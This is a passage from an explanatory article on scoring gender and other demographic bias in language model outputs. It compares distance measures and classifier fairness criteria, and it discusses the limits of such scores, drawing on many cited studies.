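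The effect extends to other occupations. When Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on one country's occupations and tested it on the other's, its MAE was 0.078 from workforce shares and 0.050 from equal shares. The first result is more informative because the model had to estimate workforce shares for jobs it had not trained on, whereas equal shares are the same for every job. It is unclear how many occupations appear in both countries' lists.

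A reader would also need the mapped-output rate, which Jiang and colleagues do not report. A post-trained model asked for the gender of a nurse may well reply that nurses can be of any gender, and they do not explain how they counted such answers. If they divided by all 100 answers, a model that never named a gender would score 0.50 against equal shares, the same as one that always said "woman". Collapse is still the more likely explanation for DPO's scores of 0.500, because DPO scored below 0.25 for every model with workforce targets, which would be impossible if most answers had named no gender.

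The most useful addition for stories would be the share of women in each occupation, which the paper shows only for short answers. Before training, Qwen2.5 7B's stories about UK occupations were twice as far from workforce shares as its short answers, with an MAE of 0.26 compared with 0.13. This could result from stronger stereotypes or from a surplus of women in most jobs. Gadhia and colleagues found such a surplus in the base version of OLMo 3, which gave nearly all of 84 occupations a higher share of women than the labour statistics do. For male-dominated jobs, a developer would need to correct these two patterns in opposite directions, but the MAE doesn't show the direction of the error.

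## How the scores relate to fairness criteria

A score such as the 0.046 that Jiang and colleagues measured for gender shows that a model's short answers are split almost equally by gender, but not whether the model is fair. Researchers have studied fairness mostly for *classifiers*, programs that sort people into outcomes such as getting or not getting a loan. One of the best-known fairness criteria for classifiers uses the same formula as the total variation distance (TV) but applies it to different distributions.

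### Demographic parity

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, describe classifiers that may involve chance, so that each person faces a distribution over outcomes. Averaging over a group's members gives the group's outcome distribution. A classifier satisfies *statistical parity* between groups S and T, up to a bias of ε, if

TV(outcomes for S, outcomes for T) ≤ ε

Demographic parity with a tolerance requires the total variation (TV) distance between two groups' outcome distributions to be at most a chosen limit. Suppose a bank shows its best credit card to 60% of men and 45% of women, and a worse one to everyone else. The TV distance between the two groups is ½ × (0.15 + 0.15) = 0.15, so the bank satisfies parity up to a bias of 0.15 but not up to 0.10.

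The bank's customers have a gender before the bank decides anything, so parity can compare its decisions about women with its decisions about men. In the nurse stories, the prompt fixes the role and the model supplies the gender. This gives a single distribution over genders and no second group to compare it with, so an output score needs a target.

In *Equalized Generative Treatment*, Vérine, Pinot and Le Bronnec (2026) found no standard names for criteria based on output shares and proposed two. A model satisfies "equalized generative odds" if all groups have equal shares of its outputs, and "matching generative odds" if each group's share equals its share in a target distribution. They named the criteria to criticise them, because a model can meet either one and still produce much worse outputs for some groups than for others. Despite the names, neither criterion is a version of equalised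 odds, which is about errors.

### Connecting parity and output shares

Bayes' rule links the two kinds of comparison. For a group g and a role r:

P(g | r) = P(r | g) × P(g) / P(r)

The left-hand side, which an output score uses, is the group's share of the characters in a role. P(r | g), which parity compares across groups, is the share of the group's characters who have that role. P(g) is the group's share of all characters, and P(r) is the share of all stories that are about the role, which depends on what people ask for.

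If role and attribute are independent, P(r | g) = P(r) for every group g, so P(g | r) = P(g) by Bayes' rule. Each group has the same share of every role as it has overall, so the groups have equal shares within a role only if they are equally common overall.

A model that makes 85% of its characters women in every role therefore satisfies parity exactly, because its women and men have the same mix of roles. However, its share of women in every role is 0.35 above the equal share of 0.5. The table compares this model with one that makes 85% of characters women in five roles and 15% in the other five, assuming that users ask for all ten roles equally often.

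| Model | Women, roles 1–5 | Women, roles 6–10 | Mean TV from equal shares | TV between women's and men's roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same share everywhere | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Share depends on role | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.70 |

In the second model, each of the first five roles accounts for 17% of the women and 3% of the men, and each of the other five for 3% of the women and 17% of the men. The average distance from equal shares is the same for both models, although the first has too many women in every role and the second strongly links gender to role. Reporting both distances would distinguish the two models.

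A model satisfies parity if it meets either equal shares in every role or Zheng and colleagues' population target, which is the same for every role in a country. A model that matches workforce shares satisfies parity only if every occupation has the same makeup, because those shares reflect the link between gender and job.

Near-parity does not guarantee that each group's share of an outcome is close to its overall share. Suppose a set of characters has equal numbers of women and men, and 1% of the women and 3% of the men are chief executives. TV between the two groups' outcomes is only 0.02. Yet by Bayes' rule, women are 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.03) = 25% of the chief executives, which is 0.25 away from equal shares. Dwork and colleagues state a result that would limit the gap between women's and men's shares of the chief executives to 0.02, but here the gap is 0.50. Their result fails when an outcome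 is rare or when the groups differ in size.

Kirk and colleagues tested GPT-2 in the same direction as parity, from gender to job. They rescaled the counts using Bayes' rule, with the gender shares of the American workforce as P(g).

### Criteria that need a true answer

In an appendix, Zheng and colleagues review thirteen fairness criteria for classifiers and conclude that none of them determines a target distribution for the attributes of invented characters. *Fairness through unawareness*, for example, requires only that a decision rule not use the protected attribute as an input. A request for a story about a nurse doesn't mention gender, so every model meets this criterion, including one that writes only about women.

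*Equalised odds* compares a classifier's errors across groups. A hiring program satisfies it if qualified women and qualified men are equally likely to get an offer, and the same holds for unqualified women and men. Checking this requires knowing who was qualified. When a language model invents a nurse, the nurse has no gender until the model writes one, so there is no true answer and no error rate to equalise. The criterion does apply if a model predicts real people's occupations from their biographies. A researcher could also compare error rates on prompts that specify the attribute, for example by counting how often a model ignores "male" or "female" before "nurse".

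A forecaster is *calibrated* if the events to which it gives a probability of 87% happen 87% of the time. As a fairness criterion, calibration has to hold within each group, so that a given risk score corresponds to the same actual risk for Black and white defendants. Matching a model's outputs to workforce shares resembles calibrating a guess about a real worker. If all someone knows about a person is that they are an American nurse, 87% is a calibrated probability that the person is a woman.

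Calibration doesn't require a separate probability for each job. Suppose a workforce has equal numbers of nurses and engineers, and women are 87% of the nurses and 15% of the engineers. Someone who gives every worker a 51% chance of being a woman is calibrated, since 51% of the workers are women. But a model whose outputs were 51% women for both jobs would miss the actual share in each job by 36 percentage points.

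Sampling from the workforce shares is also less accurate than always guessing the majority gender. Always answering "woman" is right for 87% of nurses, but answering "woman" at random 87% of the time is right for only about 77%. A model trained to guess individual nurses' gender as accurately as possible would therefore call them all women, and its TV from the workforce shares would be 0.13.

### Changing the person described

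Dwork and colleagues argue that parity is not enough even for classifiers. A firm could satisfy it by choosing unqualified members of a minority, then using their poor performance to justify discrimination later. Their alternative is *individual fairness*, which requires a classifier to treat similar people similarly:

TV(outcomes for x, outcomes for y) ≤ d(x, y)

Here d(x, y) measures how different two people, x and y, are for the task, on a scale from 0 to 1. If two loan applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances of a good offer can differ by at most 10 percentage points. Someone has to supply d, and Dwork and colleagues suggest that a regulator or a civil rights organisation could.

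Individual fairness does not guarantee parity between groups. In one example, 90% of a minority group have low credit scores, compared with 10% of everyone else. A lender that shows its better offer to everyone with a high score treats people with similar scores alike, but 10% of the minority see that offer, compared with 90% of the majority. The total variation (TV) distance between the groups is 0.80.

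*Counterfactual fairness*, which Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, compares predictions for the same person under different values of a protected attribute. The original version needs a causal model of how the attribute affects the person's other characteristics. Language model researchers usually take the simpler approach of editing the prompt. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) changes only the demographic wording and requires similar behaviour on the task, because open-ended answers rarely match word for word. *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (2025) defines a similar criterion in which the expected difference between the two responses must stay below a chosen tolerance.

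These criteria lead to *group-conditioned distances*, which compare a model's output distributions for prompts about two different groups. The prompt fixes the group, and the researcher measures another property of the output, such as sentiment. *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) derives such a distance from demographic parity. It gives each text a sentiment score from 0 to 1. If texts above some threshold count as positive, the departure from parity is the absolute difference between the two groups' shares of positive texts. Any one threshold would be arbitrary, so the paper averages this difference over all thresholds from 0 to 1, which gives the Wasserstein distance between the two sentiment distributions.

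For example, suppose every text about one group scores 0.6 and every text about another scores 0.4. At thresholds between 0.4 and 0.6, all of the first group's texts score above the threshold and none of the second group's do. At other thresholds, the groups don't differ. The difference averaged over all thresholds is 0.2, which is the Wasserstein distance. Huang and colleagues had GPT-2 write 1,000 continuations about a friend who was a baker and 1,000 about a friend who was an accountant. The distance was 0.13, and the texts about bakers were more positive.

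They used the distance in two metrics. The individual metric compares groups within each prompt template and averages the distances, while the group metric pools the texts from all templates and compares each group with all groups combined. Gaps in opposite directions can cancel when the texts are pooled, as they do across occupations, so the group metric can be zero when the individual metric is not.

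Ghosal, Gupta and Srikumar (2025) measured topics instead of sentiment in *Unequal Voices*. They had four open-weight models write texts for everyday situations, such as a patient seeing a doctor or a tenant talking to a landlord. The prompt described the person as queer, as explicitly not queer (for example, "cis man"), or with an unmarked word such as "woman". They drew 100 responses per prompt, sorted them into topics automatically, and calculated the JS divergence between the groups' topic distributions. Responses about queer people differed significantly from the others for every model and situation. For example, simulated medical conversations with queer patients were disproportionately about sexual health or transition.

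This kind of distance doesn't need an external target, but treating zero as the ideal assumes that the groups' outputs should be the same. Ghosal and colleagues accept that prompts about discrimination could reasonably produce different stories for different groups, and they defend the assumption only for neutral situations.

A score of zero can also hide a lack of variety. In *When Cars Have Stereotypes*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked image generators for objects "for men" and "for women". For cars, the JS divergence between the two groups' body types was 1, meaning the distributions did not overlap. Instructions meant to reduce stereotyping brought the groups closer but made the images within each group more alike.

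Editing a prompt can change a model's answer even if the edit has nothing to do with gender or race. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions and found that DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they paraphrased a sentence instead, it changed 14.1%, and the difference could be due to chance. They recommend testing whether a demographic edit has a larger effect than a paraphrase that changes about as many words. When they re-examined an earlier study of medical decisions this way, only 5 of 120 tests were significant. The same method found a clear gender bias when models classified biographies by occupation, so it can detect real effects.

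Running the same prompt again gives another baseline. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) found that Ministral 3 changed its decision about strong opioids in 16.0% of cases when only the random seed changed, and in 8.6% when the seed stayed the same but the patient's name suggested a different identity. Keeping the seed fixed removes some of the randomness that the baseline includes, so the comparison favours the model and could miss a small effect of identity.

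Group-conditioned distances can also disagree with other bias tests. In *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?*, Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues (2025) scored five models by the largest Wasserstein distance between the sentiment distributions of any two groups. On nationality, Llama 3.1 8B ranked third by this measure, second when a language model judged its answers to biased questions, and last on BBQ. It ranked last on BBQ partly because it often declined to answer, which BBQ counts as an error when the text contains the answer.

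### Why one model cannot meet two targets

Several criteria for classifiers are incompatible, and Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, review the proofs. For output scores, a similar result follows from the triangle inequality. Let P be the output distribution and let Q₁ and Q₂ be two targets. In any category i, the direct gap between the targets is no larger than the gap by way of P:

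|Q₁(i) − Q₂(i)| ≤ |Q₁(i) − P(i)| + |P(i) − Q₂(i)|

Adding this up over all categories and halving both sides gives

TV(Q₁, Q₂) ≤ TV(P, Q₁) + TV(P, Q₂)

In the labour statistics that Jiang and colleagues used, 21% of American software developers are women. That share is 0.29 below an equal share of 0.5, so a model's error against the workforce share and its error against the equal share must add up to at least 0.29.

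| Women among software developers | TV from workforce shares | TV from equal shares | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 0 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 40% | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| 50% | 0.29 | 0 | 0.29 |
| 85% | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.99 |

When the model's share of women is between 21% and 50%, moving it closer to one target moves it away from the other by the same amount. Outside that range, training can improve both scores at once. To satisfy both targets, a developer has to make the model respond differently to different requests, for example by using workforce shares only when a user asks for a simulated workforce.

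The inequality also limits how closely a model with parity can match the workforce. If a model produces the same share of women among nurses and engineers, its errors against the workforce for the two jobs add up to at least 0.87 − 0.15 = 0.72.

Zheng and colleagues use the triangle inequality to limit how much a score can change when only the target changes. For TV, the change can't exceed the distance between the two targets, so replacing workforce shares with equal shares can change a score for software developers by at most 0.29. The JS divergence doesn't satisfy the inequality. If one target is all women and the other all men, the divergence between them is 1 with base-2 logarithms, but the divergence between an evenly split model and each target is 0.31. The square root of the divergence does satisfy it. On that scale, replacing population shares with equal shares changed Zheng and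 colleagues' individual results by 0.21 to 0.28 on average, depending on the model.

### Differences, ratios and the four-fifths rule

TV measures differences between shares, so it gives little weight to small groups. With two categories, TV is 0.02 whether a group gets 2% of the characters against a target of 4% or 48% against a target of 50%. The first group falls short of its target by half, and the second by only a twenty-fifth.

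Dwork and colleagues describe an alternative to TV that depends on ratios. It takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two shares in each category, ignores the sign, and keeps the largest value:

D∞(P, Q) = max |ln(P(i) / Q(i))|

| Group's target share | Group's output share | TV | Log-ratio distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 48% | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 4% | 2% | 0.02 | 0.69 |
| 4% | 0% | 0.04 | Infinite |

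A small log-ratio distance guarantees a small TV, because TV is at most 1 − exp(−D∞). A distance of 0.1 keeps TV below 0.10. However, a small TV does not guarantee a small log-ratio distance, as the last two rows show. Ratios for small groups are also noisy. If a model gives a group exactly its 4% target, about 23% of samples of 100 stories will still include two or fewer members of the group, and the model will appear to have cut the group's share by at least half.

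The best-known ratio test is the four-fifths rule, from guidelines on employee selection that American federal agencies adopted in 1978. It compares selection rates, the share of each group's applicants that an employer selects. A rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. If an employer hires 30 of 100 male applicants and 20 of 100 female applicants, the ratio is 0.20 / 0.30 = 0.67, which is below 0.8, so the process fails the test.

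Suppose a researcher applies the rule to 100 stories, 40 about women and 60 about men. The ratio is again 0.67, but 40% and 60% are shares of the output, not selection rates, because the characters aren't selected from a pool of applicants. The researcher could divide each group's output share by its target share, which treats the target as the applicant pool. For a model that makes 21% of software developers women, the ratio is 1 if the target is workforce shares and (0.21 / 0.50) / (0.79 / 0.50) = 0.27 if it is equal shares. Because the result depends on the target, the researcher can't use the rule to choose one.

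The reasons for the rule don't carry over easily either. Unlike a rejected applicant, who loses the chance of a job, a character the model doesn't write loses nothing. An employer can also defend an unequal selection rate by showing that its test measures something the job requires, but a story about a nurse has no job requirement that could justify a skew. The threshold is also too strict for small samples. With two genders and equal shares as the target, each gender must make up at least 44.4% of the characters, and a perfectly balanced model would fail in about 27% of samples of 100 stories.

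The four-fifths rule is more relevant when a model chooses between applicants. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) had models compare matched résumés with different race and gender cues. In one of the most uneven results, from DeepSeek, one gender won about 56% of the comparisons and the other 44%, a ratio of 0.78, which is just below four fifths. However, each win for one résumé is a loss for the other, which widens the gap between the two rates. A system that assessed each résumé separately could have the same slight preference and still pass.

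## What a score can and cannot establish

A score against a target establishes how far a model's shares are from the target shares, not whether the model is fair. Of the 100 nurse stories, 90 were about women. If each story came from a separate call and the labels are right, the model's underlying share of women for that prompt, model version and temperature is probably between 83% and 94%. With equal shares as the target, TV is then between 0.33 and 0.44, far above the noise floor of 0.04. Someone who rejects equal shares as a standard can still accept this measurement of the gap.

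### Uses that need no fairness verdict

A count of this kind can show that a group never appears, even without an exact target for how often it should. In *More of the Same*, Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B for personas and biographies of people in 63 occupations, without mentioning gender. Each model wrote 200 texts per occupation, or 12,600 in total. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 produced no non-binary characters. About 1.6% of Americans identify as non-binary, so a model that matched the population would have written about 200. However, the labelling method required a term such as "non-binary" or "they/them" in the text, so it would have missed characters referred to only as "they".

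Developers can also use scores to compare versions of a model, as long as the prompts, labeller and settings stay the same. In male-dominated occupations, GPT-3.5 often made a small share of its characters women, while GPT-4o-mini more often made women the majority. The share of women barely changed for technicians, plumbers, janitors and carpenters. Developers could use this comparison to find where a new version behaves differently without deciding what the shares should be.

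Checking synthetic data for bias is simpler still. Suppose a hospital buys 5,000 invented patient records to train staff. It cares only about those records, not what the model would write next time, so a count of all 5,000 has no sampling error, only labelling error. The hospital also has a clear target, the makeup of its own patients.

### From a score to a verdict

Zheng and colleagues argue that calling a model unfair on the basis of a score requires two further premises. One is the *interpretation premise*, which equates unfairness in who appears with the distance between the model's limiting shares and a target. The limiting shares are those the model would produce over endlessly many answers, and the target is the one that would emerge from considering every possible justification.

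Their *adequacy premise* holds that the score a researcher actually calculated is close enough to that ideal distance. This requires three substitutions to work:

- a finite sample stands in for the limiting shares
- published statistics stand in for the population that the target refers to
- the target the researcher defended stands in for the best-justified one.

More samples reduce only the sampling error, which was already small in AP-Bench. Even the lowest of the six models' scores was more than fifteen times what a perfectly matched model could plausibly get by chance. A better census could improve the population figures. But no amount of data can rule out a better argument for a different target, and Zheng and colleagues leave open whether a single best target exists.

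Data can't support the interpretation premise, which is a claim about what fairness means. Someone who thinks a shortage of women among chief executives is worse than an equal shortage of men would reject the premise, because TV is the same for both. So would someone who mainly wants every group to appear sometimes. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a standard based on a minimum level of visibility would rank the same outputs differently. Their premise also ignores the mapped-output rate.

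A score can sometimes support a conclusion even when people disagree about the target, because changing the target changes TV by at most the distance between the two targets. For example, a model whose chief executives are all women has a TV of 0.50 from the resident population. If every defensible target is within 0.20 of the population shares, the model's TV from any of them is at least 0.30. The nurse stories do not support such a conclusion, because their TV is 0.40 from equal shares but only 0.03 from workforce shares.

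### Intersections

A model can match the target for each attribute separately and still leave out some combinations of attributes. Suppose a model writes 100 characters, and the researcher wants half to be women and half men, and half to be Black and half White. The model could meet both targets by writing 50 Black men and 50 White women, with no Black women or White men.

| | Women | Men | Total |
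|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| White | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

If half of a model's outputs are about Black women and half are about White men, its total variation distance (TV) from an even split is zero for gender and zero for race, but the model never writes about a Black man or a White woman. Against a target of 25% for each of the four combinations, TV is ½ × (4 × 0.25) = 0.5, the worst possible result for a model that is balanced on both attributes. For any such model, the joint TV is 2 × |x − 0.25|, where x is the share of Black women, so it can be anywhere from 0 to 0.5 even though the separate scores are zero.

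Researchers can remedy this by scoring combinations of attributes, but that takes more data. Two genders and seven racial groups make 14 combinations. With equal shares as the target and 100 stories, the noise floor is 0.14, compared with 0.04 for gender alone. Lowering it to 0.04 would take 1,300 stories. AP-Bench scores attributes only one at a time.

Targets for combinations of attributes are also harder to find, since labour statistics often lack them. A researcher can instead compare the joint shares with the shares expected from the model's own totals if the attributes were unrelated. In the table, half the characters are women and half are Black, so the expected share of Black women is a quarter. The distance between the actual and expected shares is again 0.5, and it measures how strongly gender and race are associated in the model's outputs.

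### Portrayal

Shares also don't measure how the stories describe people. After counting women and men, Mickel and colleagues studied how the same three models described them.

They collected at least 100 texts about each gender for every occupation and prompt, and left out occupations where either gender made up less than 10% of the texts. Within each occupation, they identified words that were significantly more common in texts about one gender. They then repeated this with prompts that specified the gender, such as "a doctor who is a woman", which gave them reference lists of words for women and for men.

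The comparison used word embeddings, which represent words as vectors so that words with related meanings are close together. Each word that marked women in the original texts was matched with the nearest word in each reference list. The score is the average distance to the women's list minus the average distance to the men's list. It was typically negative for women and positive for men, and the difference was significant for all three models.

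This result alone is not alarming, because it shows only that a model uses similar gendered vocabulary whether the user or the model chose the gender, and some of that vocabulary could be harmless. The specific words are stronger evidence of bias. Words about care, empathy, nurturing and appearance were mostly associated with women. Yoga was associated only with women, and sports such as basketball and golf only with men. Family words were more often associated with men, which reverses the usual stereotype.

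Some of their interpretations are more open to dispute. Words about excellence, academic achievement and resilience also mostly marked women. Mickel and colleagues count these words as harmful because they present success as the result of individual effort and draw attention away from unequal institutions. Another reader might see a biography that stresses a woman's doctorate as a compliment, while still accepting that the models describe women and men differently.

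Raising the share of women can also increase the amount of stereotyped text. Suppose 30% of texts about women dwell on appearance and none of those about men do. If the share of women rises from 20% to 80%, the number of such texts rises from 6 to 24 in every 100, even though women are described the same way as before. The real change between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini may have been worse, because the wording also became more gendered on average. This is a reason to check the wording whenever the shares change, though Mickel and colleagues caution that it is not an argument against reducing bias.

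### Unequal quality

A model can also write about one group less accurately or with less variety, and Vérine and colleagues proved that matched shares do not rule this out. Their theorem covers f-divergences, a family of measures that includes KL, JS and TV, computed over whole texts or images instead of categories.

The reason is easiest to see for two groups of equal size. When a model matches the groups' shares, its overall divergence from real texts is the average of its divergences for the two groups. An overall divergence of 0.10 could mean 0.10 for each group, or 0.01 for one and 0.19 for the other. According to the theorem, for any overall divergence in the allowed range and any gap smaller than that divergence, some model matches the groups' shares and has at least that gap between its worst-served group and every other group.

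This shows only that such models can exist, so Vérine and colleagues also tested real ones. They had versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 write Wikipedia-style biographies, and discarded some output until the shares of women and men matched those in the real data. They then measured precision, which is the share of generated texts that resemble real ones, and recall, which is the share of real texts that are of a kind the model can produce. With matched shares, the gap between women and men reached 25 percentage points for precision and 15 for recall.

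In most cases precision was higher for women and recall was higher for men. The biographies of women were therefore more realistic but covered less of the variety among real biographies. Whether the model serves women or men worse depends on whether realism or variety matters more. Both measures also rely on an embedding model to determine which texts are similar, and the results may differ from a reader's judgement.

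Across all the experiments, the size of the error in group shares had almost no correlation with the gaps between groups in precision and recall. A developer therefore can't treat a good score for shares as a sign of equal quality. Training on whichever group currently had the highest loss helped. For one image generator, it cut the gap in combined precision and recall from 2.2 points to 0.3, but partly by making results worse for the better-served group, whose recall fell from 91.7% to 86.6%.

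### Do scores predict behaviour in use?

A score measures bias in a model's outputs on the prompts a researcher chose, but people usually want to know about bias when the model is used for something else. The evidence on whether the score predicts that bias is mixed.

*Bias in Language Models* provides some of the strongest evidence against a strong link between bias on short artificial tests and bias on realistic tasks. It compared three short tests with three realistic tasks, which were writing bedtime stories, user personas and exercises for English learners. Of the three sizes of Llama 2, the 13B model was the least biased on all three short tests. The paper also ranked the models on each realistic task by three metrics, one of which is twice the total variation distance from equal shares. The 13B model was the least biased in only two of these nine rankings, while a model picked at random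 would average three. Nine related rankings of three models cannot rule out a weak link, but they are hard to reconcile with a strong one.

The realistic tasks also disagreed with one another. This disagreement matters more for output scores, because the tasks measured gender shares in generated text, as the nurse example does. Gender balance in a model's bedtime stories is therefore weak evidence that its user personas are balanced.

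Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, reached a more favourable result. They used the same metric for both sides of the comparison, because they blame some earlier failures to find a link on the use of different metrics. For each of 40 occupations, the metric measures how much more often a model associates the occupation with a male pronoun than with a female one. They compared the models' next-token probabilities on bare sentences with their answers to multiple-choice questions about the same sentences. The correlation across occupations was at least 0.94 for all four models. In a separate question-answering test, the correlation was at least 0.98 for age, but only at least 0.69 for religion and at least 0.42 for nationality.

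These findings are compatible. A model can link nurses to women and mechanics to men in every test, which produces a high correlation across occupations, while the strength of those links varies enough between tests to change how models rank. In Sivakumar and colleagues' own results, Llama 3 8B had the highest average bias of the four models on bare sentences but the second lowest when the prompt included worked examples. Those two tests used the same sentences, so they were much more alike than a multiple-choice question and a bedtime story. A score may predict which occupations a model will skew, but it is less reliable for choosing between models.

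Scores may not carry over between languages either. *Lost in Translation* (Kumar, 2026) gave ten open models stereotype tests in English and seven other languages. The average preference for the stereotyped answer was lower than in English for every model in every other language, but preferences on individual questions were as far from neutral as in English. They had shifted in different directions, so more of them cancelled out in the average. A question's English score correlated at 0.48 with its score when reworded in English, but at only 0.23 with its score when translated. Noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because rewording a question within Hindi or Spanish gave correlations above 0.8.

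### Allocation

The gap between a score and its consequences is especially clear when models help distribute jobs or other limited opportunities. In *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025) had ten models rate résumés and student essays. They simulated selecting only the highest-rated candidates, then checked whether common bias metrics predicted the gaps in selection rates between groups. These metrics compare two groups' ratings rather than an output distribution and a target, but they include two distance measures that are also used for that second comparison.

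| Metric | Correlation with selection gap, résumés | Correlation with selection gap, essays |
|---|---|---|
| JS divergence | −0.19 | 0.79 |
| Wasserstein distance | −0.09 | 0.86 |
| Difference in average rating | 0.13 | 0.89 |
| Rank-biserial correlation | 0.86 | 0.94 |

The first three metrics worked fairly well for essays but were useless for résumés. Cyberey and colleagues suggest this was because most of the résumé ratings were bunched together and a few were extreme.

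The distance between two groups' scores can be small even when the harm is large. Suppose a model rates every male job candidate 0.801 and every female candidate 0.800. The Wasserstein distance is 0.001, which looks negligible. But if an employer interviews only the top-rated candidates and there are enough men to fill the places, no woman gets an interview.

The rank-biserial correlation avoids this problem by using only the order of candidates. Across all pairs of one candidate from each group, it is the share in which the first group's candidate ranks higher minus the share in which the second group's does. In the example it is 1, the maximum. It succeeds partly because the simulated employer also selects by rank, which is a reason to design a metric around the decision it should predict. A gender score for stories about accountants is weak evidence of how the same model would rank accountants'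 résumés.

### When the metric becomes the training objective

A developer can train a model to improve its bias score, but whether the improvement extends to a new task depends on how different that task is from the training questions.

Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained Llama 3.2 1B to match the distribution of Americans' answers to multiple-choice opinion questions. On questions the model had not seen, training reduced the average Wasserstein distance from 0.22 to 0.13. Jo also trained separate versions on one topic each and tested each version on seven others. Results improved for nearly every pair of training and test topics, and some of the largest gains were between related topics, such as from politics to trust in institutions.

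The training did generalise, but only within one format, where the answer is a single letter. Jo also asked the original and the trained model eight open questions, 100 times each, including what they thought about the death penalty and universal healthcare. Their replies did not noticeably differ. The training changed which letters the model chose but apparently not what it wrote. Similarly, Jiang and colleagues' training balanced short answers about gender but left the stories unchanged.

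Training on open answers generalised less well and had stranger side effects. Jo trained another copy of the model on questions from the game show *Family Feud*, such as what people read besides books. Average TV on new questions fell only from about 0.74 to 0.67. The model also began to cut off about a third of its short stories and leave the punchlines out of jokes, probably because the training answers were only a few words long.

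Standard ability tests might not reveal a decline in storytelling. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the *Family Feud* version scored higher than the original model, while the version trained on opinion questions scored lower. Shrestha and Srinivasan followed good practice by checking their own retrained models on MMLU and several other standard tests, but these could miss such a decline. A developer who trains a model to write balanced stories should also have people read them.

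Training a model on a metric makes that metric weaker evidence about anything it does not measure. If a model was not trained to produce balanced gender shares, balanced shares might suggest that it has weak stereotypes about jobs. If it was, they may show only that the training worked. The model could balance gender by choosing it at random and still describe women and men in stereotyped ways, or write about only two of the four possible combinations of two genders and two races. The developer therefore needs to reserve some occupations, prompt formats and measures of portrayal for evaluation.

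### The case for a partial measure

Defenders of bias metrics can accept most of these limits. Bommasani and Liang (2022), in *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement*, define bias as the divergence of observed associations from a stated reference, so a score is only a comparison with that reference. They argue that without measurement nobody can tell whether an attempt to reduce bias worked. Their results support this, since methods presented as "debiasing" generally failed to reduce bias on their measure and sometimes increased it.

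In one study, a new measure of bias in word embeddings correlated strongly with trends in American employment, while some older measures had no correlation or a negative one. This is good evidence that the new measure captures real patterns in society, but it isn't evidence that the measure predicts harm to someone who uses a language model. The same study found that GPT-2's internal representations had stronger biases than its training data, but the text it generated did not.

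Tests of a finished product are also poorly suited to comparing many models, as *Textual Entailment is not a Better Bias Metric than Token Probability* (2025) points out. A company that releases a general-purpose model can't test every product that others will build with it. The paper tried a compromise, measuring bias in how models judge whether one sentence follows from another, but concluded that it was no better than token probabilities.

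A score is a convincing basis for a decision that is as narrow as what the score measures. For example, a publisher that generates careers stories with a fixed prompt can use gender shares to decide whether to change that prompt. Bad scores also support decisions better than good ones do. If a model never writes about women in an occupation, that is reason enough to investigate, even if its portrayal of men is excellent. A score near zero is a much weaker reason to approve a model, because its outputs can still use stereotyped wording, leave out some combinations of attributes and differ in quality between groups.

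A partial measure is not enough when a developer uses a story score to choose a model for screening résumés, or when a target for gender shares replaces any other check. Developers who rely on a partial measure could often measure more. Anyone who has already generated and labelled the stories can count combinations of attributes with almost no extra work. Comparing the wording takes more work but no new kind of data. Mickel and colleagues needed about 1,000 texts per occupation and prompt to collect 100 about each gender.
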